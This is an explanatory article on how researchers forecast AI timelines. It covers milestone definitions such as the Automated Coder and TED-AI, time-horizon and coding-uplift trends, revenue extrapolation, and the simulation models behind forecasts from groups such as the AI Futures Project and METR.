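# AI timelines: how researchers forecast the path from today's systems to superintelligence

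## What exactly is being forecast?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, up to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Careful forecasters spread probability over many possible dates rather than naming a single year. The result is called a timeline distribution.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November 2026. The update puts the chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 at 35-65%. TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

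The forecast gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which was less than fourteen months away. The remaining 35% to 65% covers 2028, the 2030s, every later decade and the possibility that such AI never arrives. Reporting this as a prediction of TED-AI in 2027 would therefore be a mistake. At the low end of the range, the other outcomes together are nearly twice as likely. The forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Its date matters because the group still expected TED-AI later as recently as August, before METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

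### The milestones

Forecasters used to argue mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, but the term has become too vague to forecast a date for. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and around the start of 2026 the commentator Dean Ball argued that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, basically met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones. Five such milestones recur in the forecasts that follow.

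An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Human engineers may still be useful at that point. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a stricter version for use in simulations. An AI placed in a present-day company, with 5% of the company's computing power, must get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI.

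AI R&D parity applies the same kind of trade to AI research as a whole. A leading company reaches it when firing all its AI researchers and engineers would set it back less than returning to the AI of 2020. The idea comes from a 2026 essay by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, which places parity between two other thresholds. At "adequacy", AI can barely keep a field going with no humans in it. Farming has not reached this point, since tractors are essential to current yields but still need people to run them. At "supremacy", removing the humans makes the work go faster. Parity is far short of supremacy, since people may still be better than AI at many important subtasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance of full automation, where firing everyone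 would slow research by only about 5%.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a much higher bar than parity, which compares AI with the company's actual staff. The formal test is based on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying and interpreting their results. A SAR must match the taste of a workforce in which every researcher is as good as the company's best, while using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

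AC, parity and SAR all concern work inside AI companies because most of these forecasts depend on automated AI research. AI that improves AI shortens the wait for the next improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that in some economic models, this loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

TED-AI covers work beyond AI research. To pass the AI Futures Project's test, a system that arrived today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It would not have to do them all at once, only any tenth of them using half the country's AI computing power. Greenblatt worries that this is a little weaker than the group intended, and also wants TED-AI to beat the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research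 that can be done remotely.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has the oddest definition because it has to describe a level of ability nobody has seen. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that exceeds the best human at a task by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. It measures these gaps in standard deviations, the usual statistical measure of spread. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, ASI must be twelve above the median. The "median professional" is also hypothetical, meaning the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the American college admissions test had trained for that job.

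The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and TED-AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and put the chance of a SAR that year at somewhat under 50%. If that estimate were compared with an AI Futures Project date for ASI, part of the apparent disagreement about speed would be a difference in vocabulary. Mowshowitz also lists end points that are not capabilities, such as the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

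The choice of definition can move a forecast by years. Cotra thinks it can easily double or triple the median wait for someone whose forecast is already within a few years. In spring 2026, Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for AI R&D parity and late 2034 for parity across everything needed to build AI hardware and win wars, including factories and mines. Cotra's medians for two similar milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. The widest gap of this kind comes from a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

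### Median, mode and percentile

The numbers below are invented, but their shape is typical.

| Arrival of the milestone | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 20% | 32% |
| 2029 | 15% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031-2035 | 18% | 75% |
| 2036-2045 | 12% | 87% |
| 2046-2060 | 5% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | 100% |

Cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that row. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The row for 2031-2035 holds almost as much probability, but spread over five years. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability passes 50%, here during 2030. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th falls in 2027 and the 90th between 2046 and 2060. Forecasters mostly avoid the ordinary average because "never" can't be averaged with dates.

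A forecast's mode and median can differ, which can confuse readers. *AI 2027* places its intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI improving AI, in 2027. But by the time it came out, lead forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. Others on the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s.

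A median alone also hides most of what a forecaster believes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's distribution for when the Automated Coder will arrive. Their 10th percentiles are almost the same, at January 2027 for Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead and June 2027 for Eli Lifland. Their medians range from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) through January 2029 (Halstead) to January 2030 (Lifland). Their 90th percentiles are decades apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. All three agree that full automation of coding could be very close, but they disagree about how likely it is to take longer. Lifland's distribution is also very lopsided, with about two and a half years between the 10th percentile and the median and then four decades between the median and the 90th percentile, a common shape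 that is explained later.

Because these forecasts are lopsided, subtracting one median from another does not give the expected time between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are around 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median estimate of the time from one to the other, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. Each stage along the way has some chance of taking very long, and these possible delays add up in the forecast for the later milestone.

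### Forecasts with an "if"

The AI Futures Project's forecasts give the probability of reaching a milestone by some date, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government intervening to slow it. The group made this assumption explicit only in August 2026. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts accounted for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had excluded them, so the group's older and newer forecasts may not be directly comparable. Greenblatt's forecasts make nearly the same assumption, but less definitely. They "mostly? probably?" exclude aggressive policy responses but include ordinary regulatory obstacles.

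Forecasting on the assumption that nobody slows down separates the difficulty of the technical problem from what governments will do about it. This is useful to somebody deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know how hard the technical problem is. But predicting what will actually happen also requires accounting for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance by a certain date if nobody slows down, thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely, and is sure that it would push TED-AI past that date. The overall chance of TED-AI by then is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

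The delay could be large. The AI Futures Project itself campaigns for a slowdown, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### What forecasters measure

To estimate how far away a milestone is, forecasters need a measure of how far AI has already come. One such measure is effective compute, which is the amount of computing power ("compute") used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. A company can get a better model by increasing either one. If it trains with four times as much compute as before, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

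Effective compute is hard to observe from outside, so forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, so either measure can be converted to the other. In August 2026, the project estimated that the frontier was at 161 points and rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, called the AECI.

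A time horizon measures an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. The longer a task takes a person, the less often the model succeeds. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fits a curve to that decline and finds the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. By this measure, according to Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Greenblatt points out that the 50% mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the AI than others of the same length, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

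How well AI does also depends heavily on whether anyone can check its work quickly and cheaply. A cheap-to-check task is one whose result a computer can test automatically at low cost. When AI rewrites a program to run faster, for example, a computer can compare the new version's output and running time with the old one's. Choosing which of ten research ideas deserves a month of a company's computing power is much harder to check. It calls for research taste, and it may take the whole month to find out whether the choice was good.

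### Faster people and faster progress

Labour uplift and progress speed-up are easy to confuse in these forecasts. Labour uplift is how many times faster people do their work because of AI. Progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of AI, and it is normally much smaller.

A baker might spend four hours of an eight-hour day kneading and the other four waiting for the oven. A machine that kneads four times as fast cuts the kneading to one hour, but the oven still takes four, so the same bread takes five hours instead of eight. The labour uplift is 4x, but the bakery runs only 1.6 times as fast.

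Experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, limits AI research much as an oven limits a bakery. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) observes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. The comparison with baking is imperfect because researchers with spare time can plan better experiments, whereas a baker can't make the oven work faster. Part of AI progress also comes from training on more compute, and faster researchers don't increase the amount of compute available.

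"Uplift" has several meanings, which Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a staff survey about one of Anthropic's models. A 4x uplift could mean that everyone does everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. It could mean that the company gets as much done as it would with four times the staff, which is worth much less. Or it could mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt uses the first meaning, which is the strongest, and calculates that even this would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

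Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress vary widely. Greenblatt's is a little over 5x. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that about 3.5x would double overall R&D, a somewhat different quantity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates perhaps 10x, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

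## How is a trend turned into a date?

The simplest way to forecast a milestone is to extend a line. A forecaster picks a quantity that has been rising along with AI's abilities, estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level it will have reached when the milestone arrives, and works out when the line gets there. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the calculation is short:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ present level)

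The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current value. A quantity at 10 that has to reach 80 needs three doublings, so if it doubles every six months, the milestone is 18 months away.

Any of these inputs can be wrong, and some errors move the forecast date more than others. Setting the target at twice its correct value adds only one doubling, or six months in this example, while doing the same with the doubling time doubles the whole wait. The quantity may also stop tracking the milestone at some point, and the arithmetic would not show it. The AI Futures Project has tried three quantities for dating the Automated Coder (AC): the time horizon, the labour uplift that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

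### Time horizons

To measure its time horizons, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and are paid to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores most of the results.

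The curve that METR fits to each model's results is logistic, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The researchers choose the h and b that best match the model's record.

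The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, which can differ widely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring more reliability mostly lowers the trend's starting point.

The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. The horizon is also different from the time an AI spends working, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

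METR's original 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

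That commentary also expected the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain had come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and companies could not keep raising their spending on it so quickly once it made up a large share of their compute. Epoch AI found that several other measures clearly accelerated at about the same time as the horizon, coinciding with the arrival in 2024 of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

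A forecaster therefore has to choose which stretch of the past to extend. Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how difficult this is. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the trend had steepened and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

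### Why the measure has weakened

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would take about 13 months to go from the low end of that range to the high end.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The added tasks didn't help for long. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, when METR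 added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Human timings are another source of error, especially for long tasks, where METR more often has to guess them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would move a forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this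 without more data.

Doubling the time horizon can also require more improvement at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to linear, which supports using the measure for recent models. Nobody knows whether it stays linear for tasks that take months or years.

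The biggest weakness in dating AC is that nobody knows what horizon it requires. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours (one working week) and extends the trend to four possible targets, using both the recent doubling time and the original one.

| Horizon assumed for AC | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
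| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| A hundred working years | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

There are reasonable arguments for each of these targets. Cotra points out that long projects are usually bundles of shorter ones. Debugging a failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month of work on an online shop divides naturally into a checkout page, an inventory panel and so on. If all long work were like this, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a software project of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The AI Futures Project worries that no finite horizon may be enough for AC. Its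 forecasters also disagree with others about how far the time-horizon trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and this assumption can change the forecast date enormously.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite of more open-ended and far longer tasks. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Press accounts say the exponential trend has held. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

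The slowdown some expected has therefore not shown up yet. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range and well below Cotra's March guess of 100 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.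 There are so few tasks of this kind that it is hard to fit a trend to them, let alone extend one.

Forecasters therefore have a good trend for one kind of work but hardly any trend for another that AC may also require. Some company data suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Critics replied that ECI may not be the best basis for inferring METR horizons and that Anthropic, which has published much less data, may be far ahead.

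Even if Naam is right, the effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a given horizon on real work by about 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work, and the delay won't be constant.

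### Coding uplift

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to programmers' labour uplift, or coding uplift. The target is easier to estimate here, since AC is defined by how useful AI is for coding. The group's simplest version has three parameters:

t = D × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is the uplift today, U* is the uplift at which AC arrives, D is the doubling time, and t is the wait. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. The group assumes that the part above 1, which is AI's contribution, grows exponentially.

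In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's published median is half a year earlier, in November 2027. The simple formula omits two effects in the group's full model that tend to make the date earlier. In that model, AI's contribution doubles faster as AC approaches, and AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

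The evidence for the three inputs varies a good deal in quality. The full model's median case gives 32x, which the group lowered to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

To estimate the doubling time, the group used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift from AI. The estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Subtracting the baseline of 1x, AI's contribution grew from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase that implies a doubling about every two months. But the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run capability trend. If the model is dated to when the trend would have reached its level, the doubling time is about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both suspected the true figure was longer.

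Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate by the same factor in both surveys, the estimate of today's uplift will be too high, but the doubling time won't be affected because it depends on the ratio between the two results. That ratio could still be distorted by differences between the surveys, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

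Kokotajlo's figure of 2x for today's uplift is a compromise between widely differing estimates. The staff survey gave 4x. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, which would suggest a higher number for coding alone. An earlier METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

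Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Inputs | Wait until AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x today, 5 months, 20x at AC) | 21 months |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months |
| Uplift at AC of 32x | 25 months |
| Uplift today of 4x | 13 months |
| Uplift today of 1.04x | 44 months |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast. The estimate of today's uplift matters far more when it is small. At 1.04x, AI's contribution is only 0.04, which has to double almost five times to reach Kokotajlo's starting value of 1. So two forecasters who agree about the trend and the target could be 31 months apart because one thinks AI makes programmers 4% faster and the other thinks 300%.

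Self-reported uplift has risen again since August. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12x. If that estimate is right, combining it with Kokotajlo's other two values leaves less than one doubling, or about four months.

A controlled experiment would be stronger evidence than surveys, and METR has piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model, run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI, it is better evidence of how fast uplift is growing than of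 its present level. It also covered only one task, which a computer can score by timing the script.

### Revenue

The third method rests on the idea that companies pay more for AI that does more useful work. AI Futures fits an exponential curve to the leading AI company's annualised revenue against ECI. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(ECI points gained ÷ 15)

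The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company will be earning when AC arrives, converts that figure to an ECI score, and estimates when AI will reach that score. Because the forecaster links revenue to capability instead of directly to the calendar, the forecast can account for other changes. If companies build data centres more slowly, for instance, ECI rises more slowly and so does the projected revenue.

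At the August pace of 15 points a year, the fit implies that revenue will keep growing tenfold annually. The group doesn't expect this to last and uses a median of five- to sevenfold. If AC arrived when revenue reached ten times its present level, the wait would be 12 months with tenfold annual growth, 14 months with sevenfold and 17 months with fivefold.

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but it is much harder to get customers to keep paying for something that isn't useful. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

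Some of that acceleration may have had little to do with better AI. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic made up more of it. After catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic might keep growing at its old pace, or it might slow to the industry's rate because it had less market share left to take. Shifts in market share especially affect the AI Futures Project's version, which tracks only the leading company. That company's revenue can jump when it wins customers from a rival, even if AI as a whole has not improved any faster.

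Revenue also depends on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers rather than for research and training, and on the profit it makes from serving them, but the fit includes neither. Even with both held constant, there is no strong reason to expect revenue to be an exponential function of ECI. The target is also a guess, and a company might reach AC but keep it for its own research, which would make its revenue a poor indicator of the milestone. The group adjusts the parameters by judgement to account for these problems, so the forecast depends less on the sales figures than it first appears to.

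### Does agreement between the methods count as confirmation?

All three methods gave similar dates for AC in August, which surprised the group. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, was struck that they had "basically the same answer, independently" and became slightly more confident. A fourth approach, comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario, gave about the same period. Kokotajlo judged that events were unfolding at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put AC in mid-2027. At 60%, it would be early 2028.

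The agreement among the three forecasts suggests that Kokotajlo's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another. Changing a single input moved the uplift forecast from 21 months to 13 or 44, so three sets of careless guesses could easily have produced dates years apart.

It is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct. The same person chose the parameters for all three methods, and two of the targets, the horizon and the revenue at AC, are close to pure judgement. Someone who already expects AC around the end of 2027 may find a revenue figure plausible partly because it fits that date, even without calculating it. The group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift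 values.

In the full model, the methods also share a simulation. Each method estimates how much effective compute AC requires, and the simulation then predicts when companies will have that much. If the simulation has effective compute growing too fast, all three dates will be too early. The data also overlap, since the revenue method relies on ECI and the correction to the uplift surveys relies on Anthropic's version of the same index.

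A better test would have different people set the parameters for each method without knowing one another's answers. The closest available evidence is the spread among the group's own forecasters, which is less reassuring. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland worked from the same three methods and mostly the same evidence, but their final medians for AC were more than two years apart, partly because of adjustments they made outside the model.

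## How does a simulation produce a distribution?

The uplift formula gives one date for each set of inputs, but a forecaster is usually unsure about all of them. Monte Carlo simulation turns that uncertainty into a distribution of dates. The forecaster gives each input a range, with some values more likely than others. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model and records the date, then repeats this with new draws, usually thousands of times. If the milestone arrives before 2030 in 60% of the runs, the model's probability of that is 60%.

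Here are five runs of the uplift formula, using invented draws.

| Run | Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait until AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.5x | 7 months | 30x | 41 months |
| 3 | 3x | 4 months | 12x | 10 months |
| 4 | 1.3x | 9 months | 40x | 63 months |
| 5 | 2.5x | 4.5 months | 15x | 15 months |

The median wait is 21 months, but the two slow runs raise the average to 30. With thousands of runs, a chart of the last column would show a timeline distribution.

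The spread in such a chart comes only from the inputs that the forecaster allowed to vary, so a fixed input adds nothing to it, even if its true value is uncertain. Running the simulation more times doesn't correct an error in the formula. If the formula assumes that uplift grows exponentially, for example, and it stops doing so next year, every run will be wrong.

Forecasters also have to decide which inputs are correlated. In runs of the AI Futures Project's model where AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. Drawing the inputs independently would produce fewer runs in which everything goes fast or everything goes slowly.

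### From brains to benchmarks

The model builds mainly on two earlier works. One is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when somebody would have that much. The report converted expected improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra compute, an idea known as effective compute. Its median date was about 2050. Later models also set a threshold in effective compute and forecast when AI will cross it.

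Cotra's report did not model AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added this in a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides a public version of his model. Davidson split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three equations are used to calculate the output of goods, hardware research and software research from capital, labour, compute and automation. The results of each time step determine how much capital, compute and automation the next one starts with.

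According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a forecasting model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model sets the threshold by extending trends in AI performance, such as the time horizon, rather than by comparing AI with the brain.

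The model simulates one leading AI company. The modellers supply forecasts of the company's compute and human workforce. Fixed percentages of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders. The model calculates how much software efficiency, the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms, grows as research succeeds.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. The curve levels off at 105%, which guarantees that AI can do all coding tasks at some finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, there would always be some coding that people did better. Thomas Kwa, who built the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

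The model then adds up the coding labour of people and AIs:

coding labour = (average of G⁻² over all tasks)^(−1/2)

G is the amount of labour, human and AI combined, going into a task. The negative exponent makes total coding labour depend mostly on the tasks with the least labour, so AI can't make up for a neglected task by doing more of another. If AI did half of all coding tasks almost instantly and the human coders moved to the other half, each remaining task would get twice as much human labour. Total coding labour would rise only 2.8-fold, however fast the AI was. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, since many people or AIs working in parallel can't always divide the work well. The model therefore takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as much labour gets the code written about ten times as fast.

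Faster coding is useful only if the company can run more experiments. The model combines the two in a similar equation:

experiments completed = (a × Kʳ + (1 − a) × Lʳ)^(1/r)

K is experiment compute and L is coding labour, each adjusted for diminishing returns. The weight a sets how much compute matters, and r is about −0.155. Because r is negative, even unlimited coding labour produces only a limited number of experiments. The limit depends heavily on a. If K stays at 1, the limit is about 87 times the starting rate when a is 0.5, but only 10 times when a is 0.7. The modellers' 90% interval for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times, so they are very uncertain about how much compute would limit research.

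Research taste drives the second stage, which ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the model's default settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile got 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves steadily as effective compute grows. AI replaces the company's researchers as it overtakes them, and the company's overall taste is the average after these replacements. At first this changes little, because AI is replacing the weakest researchers. Once AI is better than most of the staff, the company's taste improves about as fast as AI's does.

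Multiplying taste by experiments completed gives research effort, which raises software efficiency:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has already become four times as efficient, the company needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. The gain in software efficiency raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste, which raises research effort again.

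This loop operates throughout the model, but it determines almost everything that happens in the third stage, after AI has replaced the human researchers. Depending on how β compares with the growth of AI's research taste, the loop can produce superintelligence within months or stall until the company gets more compute.

### Which inputs matter most

Kwa counted 33 parameters in the December model, but the date of the Automated Coder (AC) depended mainly on the time horizon AC would require, the current doubling time and how superexponential the trend was. Kwa found that changing the last of these alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, AC was delayed by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

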